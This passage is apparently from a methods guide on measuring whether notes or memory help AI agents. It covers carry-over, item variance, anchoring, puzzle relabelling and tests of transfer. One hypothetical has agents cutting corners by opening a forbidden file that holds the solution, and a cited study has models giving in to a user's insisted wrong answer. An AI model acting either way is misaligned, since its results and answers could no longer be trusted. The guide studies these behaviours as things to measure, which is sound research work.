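The clearest case of copying that looks like learning comes from a narrower test, in which Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles that all required the same strategy, and it updated its memory as it went. Accuracy remained stable on exact repeats of those puzzles but collapsed on simple variations, because the memory fit the particular puzzles instead of the strategy they shared. Testing only the original puzzles, as an experiment with a single reused puzzle does, would not have revealed the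 problem. Liu's worlds with hidden rules avoid this by giving each generation a new instance.

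## Comparing arms on a single puzzle

A team can also compare two arms without building a chain. Suppose 200 agents attempt the courier puzzle after receiving a note with advice, and another 200 attempt it without a note. The arm with notes succeeds in 60% of runs and the arm without notes in 50%. Before concluding that such advice helps agents, the team has to know whether the runs were independent and whether the difference would also appear on other puzzles.

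### When 200 runs count for fewer

Carry-over makes the runs in an arm resemble one another, so each extra run adds less information. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then R runs are worth only about

R / [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because the agents share a folder, reduces 200 runs to the equivalent of 18. Chains are an extreme case. If agents copy 90% of the answers they inherit, right or wrong, 25 chains of eight measure the average success rate about as precisely as 32 independent runs.

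Carry-over can start with an ordinary software bug. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested whether a memory aid helps a coding agent. Small trial runs exposed an error in the file paths that would have let agents working on different tasks at the same time share their notes, and the results would still have looked plausible.

A team can prevent carry-over by starting every run with an empty history, memory and workspace, or account for it by treating each chain as a single observation. But even 200 perfectly isolated runs on one puzzle measure performance only on that puzzle.

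### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into this problem with words. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) imagine a study in which a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The researchers want to conclude that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. But the six words also differ in other ways, and testing more people on the same six can't show how the region would respond to other nouns and verbs.

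In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Statisticians treat items as "fixed" when their conclusions concern only those items, and as "random" when the items are a sample from a larger population. The fallacy is to analyse the items as fixed and then draw conclusions about the population. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same mistake in studies that use photographs of particular people to represent a social group. They recommend mixed models, which estimate variation among participants and among items together.

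In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, ignoring variation between items raised the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Adding participants makes the problem worse. When Westfall and colleagues simulated moderate variation between items, allowing for it reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 items, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items. Agent experiments are especially exposed to this problem because runs take the place of participants and are easy to add.

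Evaluations of language models have had the same problem. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic made 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics questions by changing names and numbers. Its paper reported that 25 models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning ability. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with an analysis that resampled whole questions, each with all its variants, instead of individual answers. Only eight models showed a significant change. This weakens the claim about models in general, though the other twelve may still have been affected.

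### How precisely one puzzle measures an arm difference

The size of the error depends on how much the effect of an arm varies between puzzles. Suppose the score of each run is the sum of five parts:

overall mean + average effect of the arm + difficulty of the puzzle + puzzle-by-arm effect + run-to-run noise.

The puzzle-by-arm effect is how much better or worse an arm does on a particular puzzle than the first three parts predict. For example, advice to place the most restricted courier first might help a lot on one puzzle and not at all on another. V is the variance of these effects, and E is the variance between runs of the same arm on the same puzzle. Both arms attempt the same P puzzles, R times each.

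Subtracting one arm's average from the other's cancels the difficulty of the puzzles. The puzzle-by-arm effects add V/P to the variance of each arm's average, and the noise adds E/(PR). If these contributions are independent in the two arms, the difference between the arms has variance

2V/P + 2E/(PR).

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the average difference over all puzzles of that kind. Extra runs on the same puzzles shrink only the second term of the variance.

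This example uses 200 runs per arm, V = 0.01 and E = 0.25. When each run either succeeds or fails, 0.25 is the largest possible value of E, and it occurs at a success rate of 50%. The value of V is only illustrative, and it means that the true difference between the arms varies from puzzle to puzzle with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The last column shows how often a test that ignores V and aims for 5% false positives would report a difference between arms that are equal on average.

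| Puzzles | Runs per arm on each puzzle | Standard error | False positives if the test ignores V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15.0 points | 51% |
| 4 | 50 | 8.7 points | 26% |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 points | 14% |
| 40 | 5 | 5.5 points | 7% |
| 200 | 1 | 5.1 points | 5% |

An analysis that ignores V gives a standard error of 5 points in every row, so the 10-point lead for the arm with notes is two standard errors and counts as significant. When V is included, as it must be to generalize to other courier puzzles, the lead is less than one standard error. Ten times as many runs on the same puzzle would make the mistake more likely, because the apparent standard error would fall to 1.6 points and the real one only to 14.2, raising the false positive rate to 83%.

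The team can't estimate V from one puzzle, because the arm's average effect and the puzzle-by-arm effect always appear together in the data. With several puzzles, the team doesn't need to know V in advance. It can measure how much the difference between the arms varies from puzzle to puzzle, and this variation reflects both V and E.

Other researchers divide the uncertainty in a similar way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a larger, unseen population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from repeated answers to the same question. The model in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes an interaction between items and prompt variants, which corresponds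 to the puzzle-by-arm effect. It counts different agent software as different variants. Anthropic reports that standard errors that allow for related questions can be more than three times the naive ones, compared with a ratio of three in the first row of the table.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues calculate the same trade-off for one agent's average score in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task, 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The gain is usually smaller when two arms run on the same puzzles, because differences in puzzle difficulty cancel out.

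Adding more puzzles does not help if they all share a flaw. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that a narrow choice of items can affect what an experiment measures, as well as how widely its result applies. The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that researchers have focused on the number of items and neglected how they choose them. If every courier puzzle in a set has a default answer that also appears in the notes, forty of them will give a precise estimate of something other than the intended effect.

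### How much the effect of an arm varies in practice

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, and compared their final choices with a simple scripted rule's. The candidates' hidden values came from real protein data with the names scrambled, and the best candidate always scored 8.76. On one protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose candidates 5.07 units worse than the rule's (95% interval 4.68 to 5.47). On the other, its choices were only 0.02 units worse, effectively a tie, so the narrow interval for the first protein did not predict the result for the second.

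Results from isolated runs on one problem can also depend heavily on a single answer. On the first protein, GPT-6.1 Sol appeared to beat the scripted rule by 0.28 units (0.06 to 0.53), but it chose the same candidate in 12 of its 30 runs. When Karim and Keon kept those runs together in the analysis, the interval widened to include zero.

The effect of experience varies just as widely. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use a software tool, such as a calendar, after the tool has changed without warning. In one case, the calendar's participant field is renamed from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepts a request with the old name, but stores the event without participants. Some agents had completed an earlier task on the current version of the tool, some on the other version, and some had no experience. All then attempted the same final tasks.

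When the documentation was complete, out-of-date experience lowered performance by between zero and 79 percentage points compared with valid experience, depending on what had changed. The drop was zero when the change affected who receives an email reply by default, and 79 points when it affected how a calendar records the length of an event. A team that had tested only the email change would have concluded that out-of-date experience is harmless.

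Xu and colleagues report standard errors of one or two points for the main categories of change, but acknowledge that these treat the tested changes and models as fixed and may be too small. Treating the nine published results for separate changes as a sample gives an average drop of about 55 points, with a standard error of about 8. This calculation is rough because three of the changes appear twice with different tool definitions. The drop is still clearly real, but its size is much less certain than the reported standard errors suggest.

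Some of the variation comes from the model's default. When the documentation didn't explain how the calendar numbered the months, agents without experience succeeded every time if January was month 1, but only 40% of the time if it was month 0. Agents with valid experience succeeded on both versions, so the measured benefit of experience was zero when January was month 1 and about 60 points when it was month 0. Xu and colleagues ran every change in both directions, so the result didn't depend on one version alone.

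### Giving every arm the same puzzles

The solution to a large V is to add more puzzles and run every arm on all of them. If each arm has its own set, differences in difficulty no longer cancel, and the variance of the difference between arms grows by 2D/P, where D is the variance of puzzle difficulty and P is the number of puzzles per arm. If the success rate varies between puzzles with a standard deviation of 20 points (D = 0.04), using separate sets raises the standard error from 5.5 to 7.1 points with 40 puzzles per arm, and from 15 to 32 points with one.

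Such differences arise easily. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants in GSM-Symbolic contained larger numbers than the original questions. Accounting for this removed the significant change in four of the eight models that had shown one, so some of the apparent failure to reason may have been due to harder arithmetic.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends comparing conditions item by item whenever they share items. Xu and colleagues did this with tasks such as scheduling a specific meeting with specific people. They gave every arm the same tasks, and when they resampled tasks to estimate uncertainty, they kept each task's results from all arms together. The agent's earlier task always involved a different meeting, so it could copy how it had called the tool but not the details of the new event. This is the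 useful kind of reuse, in which the arms share each task but no agent has seen it before.

Karim and Keon also paired the conditions by random seed, so an agent's third measurement of a given candidate, for example, had the same error in every condition. Even with this pairing, chance produced a misleading result. Telling DeepSeek V3.1 which rule to use for its final choice appeared to improve that choice by 0.070 units, and the result remained significant after correction for six comparisons. On 120 new seeds with the same candidates and prompts, the improvement was only 0.008 units.

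### Comparing an arm with itself

An A/A comparison shows how large a difference chance can produce. The team runs the same arm twice and analyses the two sets of runs as if they came from different arms.

Renor's coding agent regularly lost earlier findings when its software shortened a long conversation, so in one arm Renor gave the agent a reminder of its latest finding. The agent solved 29 of 48 tasks with the reminder and 25 without it, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. Renor then compared two sets of runs without the reminder. The agent solved 28 tasks in the second set, 6.3 percentage points more than in the first, although nothing had changed. Nine tasks had a different outcome in the second set.

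The original lead also rested on very few tasks. Five were solved only with the reminder and one only without it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes, uses only these six tasks, where the arms differed. If each were equally likely to favor either arm, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time.

Renor next tried 50 new tasks, on which the agent solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. Using new tasks follows the advice of Westfall, Judd and Kenny, who argue in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that a replication needs new items as well as new participants. The new tasks also ran on different hardware, but neither result was significant, so the reversal needs no special explanation.

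A single A/A difference could be close to zero by luck, so the number of tasks that change outcome is more informative. Renor calculated that, with nine changes in 48 tasks, the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

An A/A comparison on a single puzzle leaves out the puzzle-by-arm effect, because both sets of runs share it and it cancels. The variance of their difference is therefore only 2E/(PR). In the example with 200 runs per arm, two sets from the same arm would typically differ by about 5 points, so a 15-point lead for the notes would look secure. The comparison can show that the lead is unlikely to be chance on this puzzle, but it doesn't measure how the notes would perform on others.

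An A/A comparison may reveal carry-over if the second set can use material left by the first, because the two sets' results should then differ systematically. The comparison will not detect carry-over that affects both sets equally.

### How anchoring distorts the difference between arms

An earlier answer can change what the comparison measures, even when the runs are independent and the arms share many puzzles. It can hide a real difference between the arms, create one that has little to do with the treatment, or remove the situation that would prompt the behaviour the team wants to count.

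Anchoring hides a difference between arms when agents in both arms copy the answer. Suppose two kinds of advice would lead to success rates of 30% and 50%, but every note also contains a correct timetable, which 90% of agents copy. If the rest attempt the puzzle themselves and succeed at those rates, overall success is 93% in one arm and 95% in the other. In general, if a share c of agents in each arm copy a correct answer, the difference between the arms is multiplied by 1 − c. Detecting the two-point difference would take about 24 times as many runs as detecting the original 20-point difference.

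Agents can also copy a procedure that hides an effect. In most of Xu and colleagues' experiments, agents completed the earlier task themselves, and out-of-date experience lowered performance by 54 points compared with valid experience. When the researchers instead wrote the record of the earlier task and included a step that checked the stored result, 84% of agents with out-of-date experience made a similar check in the final task. The difference fell to 11 points.

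Anchoring can make two arms differ when only one of them sees an answer. With incomplete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and out-of-date experience lowered it to 23%. In the out-of-date arm, every agent's first attempt used the meaning from the old version. The apparent effect of experience was therefore +37 or −40 points, depending on whether what the agents copied was still correct. Likewise, in the courier experiment, the timetable in the note could make the arm with notes win or lose even if the advice beside it was useless.

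The third distortion affects experiments that count a behaviour instead of success. An agent that already has an answer has less reason to search for one. Xu and colleagues found that agents without experience searched the documentation before their first attempt in every run where only the documentation named the fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether the experience was valid or out of date.

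This can make a treatment look useless. When a general instruction at the start of the conversation told agents to check the documentation first, 98% did so in the earlier task but only 4% in the final one. A team that looked only at the final task might conclude that the agents don't follow such instructions. But almost the same instruction made every agent search when it came at the end of the final request, so the wording was not the problem.

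By the same reasoning, an agent with an answer should be less likely to ask for help or cut corners, such as by opening a file that contains the solution. This is an inference, since the experiment measured documentation searches, not these behaviours. Suppose 20% of agents without an answer would open the forbidden file. If 90% of agents in the arm with notes copy the timetable and the rest behave like agents without an answer, only 2% of that arm would open it. The notes would appear to have made the agents more honest, even though most of them didn't need the file because they already had an answer. Counting only the agents that didn't copy would not fully correct the comparison, because they may differ from the others, for example by being less willing to trust a note.

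## Randomising the valid answers

When a puzzle is reused, an agent can always succeed by copying an earlier correct answer. A team can make copying less useful without writing a new puzzle, either by relabelling the courier puzzle for every run or by adding clues that make a different timetable the only correct one each time. To measure how strongly agents copy, the team can also show each agent a valid timetable that a program drew at random.

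### Relabelling the puzzle for every run

Relabelling keeps the structure of the puzzle but changes its presentation:

1. A program lists every valid timetable for the original puzzle.
2. Before each run, it draws a random renumbering of the slots and a random order for the couriers' restrictions, and saves both.
3. The agent solves the puzzle in this form.
4. The program checks the answer against the rules the agent saw, then translates it back into the original slot numbers.
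5. The team compares the translated answers.

Suppose the program renumbers slots 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3. Ada and Ben now share slots 2 and 4, Cleo cannot take slot 5, and Dan cannot take slot 1. An agent that starts with the most restricted couriers and gives each the lowest-numbered slot available to them puts Ada in 2, Ben in 4, Cleo in 1, Dan in 3 and Eve in 5. In the original slot order, that timetable is Ben, Ada, Eve, Cleo, Dan, instead of the Ada, Ben, Dan, Cleo, Eve that the same method would produce without the renumbering.

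Relabelling also exposes literal copying. If the note keeps its writer's slot numbers, an agent that copies them will usually break a rule, because the copied timetable stays valid under only 6 of the 120 ways to renumber five slots (5%). The team should therefore also compare the answers as written. An agent that hasn't seen the note could match its slot numbers in at most about 5% of valid answers, so frequent matches would be strong evidence of copying. If the team translates the note into the new numbers, an agent can again copy it and give a valid answer.

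When two arms run on the same puzzle, they should use the same renumberings, so that an awkward one affects both. The *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) applies this principle to software tools, randomising the order in which agents see them but keeping that order fixed across all runs that branch from the same starting history.

Presentation also strongly affects the choices of larger commercial models. Wang and colleagues reflected Sudoku and Minesweeper boards left to right, top to bottom or both, and mapped the answers back to the original cells. On average, a reflection shifted 68% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to different cells, 80% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 92% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 21% of people's.

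In another test, people and models answered a transformed version of a puzzle before the puzzle itself. Models chose the counterpart of their first answer only slightly more often than expected. The increase was 3–8% of the largest possible, compared with 25% for people. This suggests that a transformation can break the link between answers. But the models saw both puzzles in one image and answered them together, so the result may not apply to an agent that reads a note.

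### How far relabelling spreads the answers

Hou and Tang randomised the presentation of their puzzles for every request. They relabelled the values and shuffled the order of the entities' facts in the symbolic puzzles, and shuffled the lists of values, the attributes and the clues in ZebraLogic. Breadth, their measure of how evenly a model spreads its valid answers, rose by 28–39 percentage points on the symbolic puzzles and by 13–26 on ZebraLogic.

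On symbolic puzzles with six solutions, Qwen3-1.7B's breadth rose from 41% to 77%, equivalent to choosing evenly among 4.6 solutions instead of 2.5. Two independent runs then agree about 22% of the time, down from 40% and close to the 17% expected if all six solutions were equally likely. A repeat rate of 40% would therefore suggest copying after the increase, but not before it, when independent runs already agreed that often.

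The models lost few valid answers. On the symbolic puzzles, validity stayed within 3 points of its original level in all four models. On ZebraLogic, it fell by 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and the interval included a loss of almost 8 points, so that model failed the test Hou and Tang had set in advance, while the other three passed.

They also tried other ways to vary the answers. The table gives the change in breadth, in percentage points, across the models tested.

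| Method | Symbolic puzzles | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised presentation | +28 to +39 | +13 to +26 |
| A random search order for the model to follow | +26 to +42 | +11 to +24 |
| Higher sampling temperature (+0.25) | +2 to +9 | up to +9 |
| An instruction to list all solutions, then choose one at random | −10 to +23 | not tested |
| An instruction to choose a solution uniformly at random | −2 to +2 | +1 to +5 |

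Supplying a search order works about as well as randomising the presentation, but it made outputs on ZebraLogic 14–72% longer, compared with 2–6% for randomising. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable text more likely, lowered Olmo's validity on ZebraLogic by almost 9 points. Listing all the solutions first lowered its validity on the symbolic puzzles by 20 points.

Asking for a random choice barely helps. The ordered-search account predicts this, because the instruction leaves the order of the puzzle unchanged and the model reaches the same first solution. Models are also generally poor at choosing randomly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older model, for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered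 37 in 52% of calls.

Instruction tuning seems to make this worse. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned version chose numbers less uniformly in all 15 usable pairs. A program has to make every random draw in these procedures, because an agent asked to pick a random timetable may well pick its default.

### Adding clues that leave one answer

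A relabelled puzzle still has six correct answers. Extra clues can reduce them to one, which changes from run to run:

1. A program draws one of the six valid timetables at random as the target.
2. It finds the smallest set of facts that rules out the other five, and adds those facts to the puzzle.
3. A solver confirms that only the target remains.
4. The agent solves the puzzle, and the program accepts only the target.

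If the target is Ben, Ada, Dan, Eve, Cleo, it is enough to add that Ada has slot 2 and Eve has slot 4. The next run might instead add that Ada has slot 1 and Eve has slot 5. An inherited timetable is then correct at most one time in six.

In the earlier calculation, success in a chain reached 79% by generation 8 when agents solved the puzzle alone 30% of the time, copied 90% of correct answers and rejected all wrong ones. If each generation has a new random target, a copied answer can add little, and success never exceeds 41% (0.3 + 0.63 × 1/6). Any rise above that would have to come from something other than copying the old timetable.

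The program should draw from all six timetables, even though it will sometimes choose the one in the note. If it always avoided that timetable, the note would reveal one answer that was certain to be wrong.

Puzzle generators use similar methods to build whole puzzles. *BeyondBench* (2025) draws a random valid assignment, then adds constraints until no other assignment fits. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) keeps a suggested clue only if it changes the number of solutions. Once a single solution remains, the generator removes each clue in turn and restores it only if the puzzle would otherwise have several solutions.

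Some targets need more added clues than others, and each extra clue leaves the agent less to work out. In Hou and Tang's symbolic puzzles, one added assignment was enough to single out 197 of the 288 solutions, but 84 needed two and 7 needed three. Both arms should therefore receive the same targets and clues. This procedure suits experiments that measure success rather than which valid timetable an agent prefers, because the clues leave only one correct answer.

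### Showing a random valid answer

To measure copying itself, the team can keep all six answers correct and randomise the one that the agent sees:

1. For every run, a program draws one of the B valid candidates, each with probability 1/B.
2. In one arm, the agent sees the drawn candidate. In the control arm, it sees no earlier answer, and the program keeps its draw hidden.
3. In both arms, the program records whether the agent's answer matches the draw.
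4. The team subtracts the control arm's match rate from the other arm's.

The difference, or pull, is the excess repeat rate for a randomly chosen earlier answer. Its advantage is that the team knows the baseline in advance. Suppose an agent in the control arm gives solution w with probability q(w), and all its outputs are valid. The hidden draw equals w with probability 1/B, whatever the agent does, so the chance of a match is

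Σ q(w) × 1/B = 1/B,

because the probabilities q(w) add up to 1. The agent's default makes no difference. If it gives one timetable 65% of the time and each of the other five 7% of the time, it matches the default more often when the program draws it and the others less often, and the average is (65 + 5 × 7) / 6, or 17%.

If agents that see a random timetable return it in 45% of runs, and would have returned it in 17% without seeing it, the pull is 28 points. With 200 runs, its standard error is about 3.5 points. If some agents copy the timetable and the rest answer as they would have anyway, about a third copy.

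If the timetable came from another agent's unaided run, the same 45% would not be evidence of anchoring, because two independent agents with these preferences already agree that often. Drawing the timetable at random removes this agreement, leaving only the effect of seeing the answer.

The control arm is still useful, because agents sometimes give invalid answers. If only a share v of its answers are valid, the baseline falls to v/B, or 15% when v is 90% and B is 6. The control also shows whether seeing an answer changes how often agents succeed. The two arms should differ only in the answer, so the control prompt needs neutral text of the same length in place of the answer. Owusu and colleagues used strings of Xs. They also averaged over 20 random orders of the answer options for each question, so that a preference for a particular position would not distort the result.

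The team should also report the pull for each candidate, because the average can hide a large effect on answers that agents seldom give.

Wang and colleagues also used a design with a fixed baseline. On boards with five to seven valid answers, they highlighted about half of the valid cells in one version and the rest in another. Each version also highlighted an equal number of invalid cells. Averaged across the two versions, a solver that ignored the highlighting would choose from the highlighted half 50% of the time, whatever its preferences.

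Highlighting raised that share by 49 or 50 points for the three models, almost the maximum, and by 23 points for people. The effect on the models is very large, but a solver might reasonably take a gold outline as a hint from the puzzle's author. For the same reason, a note should not suggest that someone recommends the random timetable, unless the team wants to measure the effect of a recommendation.

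### Adding an arm with invalid answers

Agents may favour the valid timetables they are shown without having checked them first. To help test this, a further arm can show an invalid timetable, such as Ada, Ben, Cleo, Eve, Dan, which breaks only the rule that Cleo cannot take slot 3. If agents often return the valid timetables but almost never the invalid one, they probably check before they copy, which is a sensible shortcut. If they return both about equally often, they are copying without an effective check. They may also fail more often without repeating the invalid timetable, which would mean that seeing it disrupted their own attempt.

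The 1/B baseline does not apply here because the timetable is not one of the valid candidates. The baseline has to come from the control arm, which measures how often agents make the same mistake without seeing the timetable.

Models adopt a wrong answer much more often when it is harder to check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer over three turns. The logic questions came in pairs that shared the same clues but differed in how many were needed to refute the wrong answer. With reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 29.7% when it took 4 to 16.

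On the harder questions, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the question on their own and 3.5% of the time when they could. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also ran at maximum reasoning effort, and neither gave in on any of these questions. In the courier puzzle, one rule is enough to refute the invalid timetable, so agents may resist it even if they would copy a subtler mistake. The team could use invalid answers that take different numbers of rules to refute.

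Any explanation given with the answer also matters. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), the error rate rose from 5.2% without advice to 27.6% with a wrong note that gave no reason, and to 40.2% when the note also gave a false reason. If only the notes with valid timetables contain reasons, the comparison will partly measure the effect of the reasons.

### What relabelling leaves in place

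Answers remain somewhat concentrated after relabelling. Before randomising the ZebraLogic puzzles, Hou and Tang predicted how widely the answers would spread if models kept using the same mixture of search procedures. The default's share of valid answers was 11–13 points higher than predicted. For Olmo, breadth on the eight puzzles with three solutions fell slightly, from 62% to 59%. The team therefore still has to measure how often unaided agents agree after relabelling.

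Relabelling can also make a puzzle harder. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every meaningful name in 360 planning tasks with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 tasks, down from 245, GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 93, down from 157. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens, so a small drop in success can understate the added difficulty.

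The choice of new labels can affect performance. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 35 games, replacing the symbols reduced performance only mildly. Random strings did better than generic terms such as "term1" and "term2", perhaps because similar labels are easy to confuse. Swapping the existing labels, as in the courier example, is probably safer because it introduces no unfamiliar words. A team can check whether relabelling changes the difficulty by comparing success rates without notes on the original and relabelled versions.

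A note can also contain information that still applies after the slots are renumbered. Suppose the advice is to give Cleo the slot that Dan cannot take, and Dan the slot that Cleo cannot take. This mentions no slot numbers, but it leads to the same arrangement of Cleo, Dan and Eve under every renumbering. The team would see agents repeat the arrangement but could not tell whether the agents had learned a method or received a disguised answer.

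More general methods also still work when the answers are randomised, which is desirable if the experiment is meant to measure learning. In Liu's worlds with hidden rules, a 300-character statement of the rules raised the share of successful lives from 0.6% to 95.8%, although every life used a different instance. Models may also recognise a familiar kind of puzzle without a note. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the box-pushing game Sokoban from its structure after Corrêa and colleagues had replaced every name.

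### Checking the puzzle and the answers

All three procedures depend on a complete list of valid answers. If the courier puzzle had a seventh valid timetable that the team had missed, the program would mark some correct answers wrong, and the 1/6 baseline would no longer hold exactly. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) intended each logic puzzle in *SymStep* to have one solution, but an automated check found that two of the puzzles had two solutions.

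With five couriers, a program can test all 120 possible timetables, but larger puzzles need a constraint solver. The check should use the text the agent will see, because an error may be in the prompt rather than the underlying puzzle. After finding that their prompts still displayed deleted clues, Hou and Tang had a program read every prompt as displayed, solve it and compare the solutions with the intended set.

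The program that reads the answers needs testing too, because a new presentation can change how agents write them. When Hou and Tang gave models a random search order on ZebraLogic, measured validity fell by 63–76 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 26–34 points for Olmo under their original program. With a revised program that accepted more spellings and layouts, it changed by less than 4 points. Nearly all the apparent failures were answers that the original program could not read.

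## Changing the puzzle and the task family

Randomising the answers makes copying less useful, but every agent still works on the same underlying puzzle. To find out whether agents have learned something they can use elsewhere, a team has to change the puzzle, and eventually the kind of puzzle.

### Three levels of test

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between tests that repeat the same task, tests that use an unseen variant from the same family, and tests that use a different task sharing some structure with the earlier ones. A good result has fewer possible explanations when the test puzzle is less similar to the earlier ones.

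| Test puzzle | What may have carried over | What a gain from notes supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same instance | An answer, a method or a rule | The notes help with this puzzle |
| New instance of the same family | A method or a rule | The notes contain something that holds across the family |
| New family | A more general method | The notes contain something that holds beyond the family |

In the courier experiment, a note that contains a timetable helps mainly with the puzzle that timetable was made for. The trick of giving Cleo and Dan each other's forbidden slots works on every puzzle built this way but doesn't help with planning a route. Advice to deal with the most restricted item first could help with timetables, routes and many other puzzles.

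At each level, the team should compare agents with and without notes on the same test puzzles. Gains at different levels are not directly comparable. *CLIN* (2023) tested an early memory agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. Memory raised the agent's first-attempt scores by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks. The larger gain on new tasks doesn't necessarily mean that lessons transfer better to more distant problems, because the two test sets may differ in difficulty and in how much room they leave for improvement.

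### Repeating the same task

A benchmark can cover many task families and still repeat the same instance when it retests a task. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks with 502 sub-problems, in families such as log analysis and invoice processing. In one condition, an agent attempts a task and then writes a "skill", a document of reusable instructions, from a summary of that run. A fresh agent then attempts the same task with the skill. Both attempts use the same input files, and the summary includes grading details and excerpts of the output, so a skill could contain answers as well as a method. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not test transfer to new tasks.

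The results varied widely. In the nanobot framework, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 94.5% with skills from its first run and 91.0% without them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.0% in the skill condition and 77.8% without skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written no skills, so bad skills can't explain the 1.0% score, and something else in the procedure probably failed.

Peng and colleagues also tried different skills on four tasks. Scores rose by 4.1 points with skills the agent wrote before starting, by 1.5 points with an irrelevant skill, and by 19.8 points with an empty one. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the difference, but they give no reason to think the skills' content helped. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, unrelated summary cards helped two models about as much as related ones, so the cards' content may not have mattered there either. A team therefore needs an arm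 with irrelevant notes at every level, including on new puzzles.

### A new instance for every life

In Liu's worlds, the rules stay the same from one agent to the next but the answers change. Each agent plays one life, which ends when it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a fatal rule. Its score is the number of marks it earns on the way to the goal, from 0 to 5. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the agent makes one other move between the two presses. None of this is explained on the screen, and the worlds use invented names so that models can't rely on what they learned in training.

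Liu compared six conditions. The table gives the results for gpt-6.1-sol across all 56 worlds. In the four conditions with a sequence of eight lives, the score is the average of lives 5 to 8.

| Condition | What the agent receives | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | 1.96 |
| Relay | A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one life | 3.77 |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note, whose writer could also read the full record of all earlier lives | 4.16 |
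| Record relay | The full record of all earlier lives | Run on ten worlds only |
| Memory | Its own full history, because one agent plays all eight lives | 4.41 |
| Oracle | The designer's note, which states the rules in at most 300 characters | 4.96 |

The four sequences use the same instances in the same order. Notes raised the score from 1.96 to 3.77. Replayed solutions worked in at most 5% of cases, so most of this gain must have come from rules or methods. The other five models also did better with notes.

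But all six models learned less through notes than a single agent did by keeping its history. Notes lost between 19% and 48% of the benefit of a full history, depending on the model. After eight generations, chains on four of the models did as well as a single agent after about four lives. Chains on the other two did as well as a single agent after 2.5 and 3 lives.

Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, it scored 1.65 in the ordinary relay, 3.47 when the writers could read the full record, 4.29 when the players received that record, and 4.24 when one agent played every life. Changing the agent therefore did not lower the score, and letting the writers read the full record recovered 70% of the loss without making the notes any longer. Choosing the worlds with the largest losses may exaggerate that share, which was 61%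 across all 56 worlds.

Liu graded the notes fact by fact to see what was passed on. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. When a fact was missing, the next note included it only 14% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, at about 6% of facts in late notes, but the next note repeated 60% of them and corrected 16%. New puzzle instances therefore stop most copied answers from working, but they don't stop agents from copying a mistaken rule. Some repeated mistakes may not have been copied, since later agents on the same model could reach the same wrong conclusion independently.

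Note length also affects how much a chain appears to learn. On the ten worlds with the largest losses, raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased gpt-6.1-sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83. At 300 characters, asking the agent to revise its old note or write a ledger of confirmed facts made little difference. Each chain stayed in one world, so the experiment does not show whether agents learned anything they could use under different rules.

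### Old answers and old methods on new inputs

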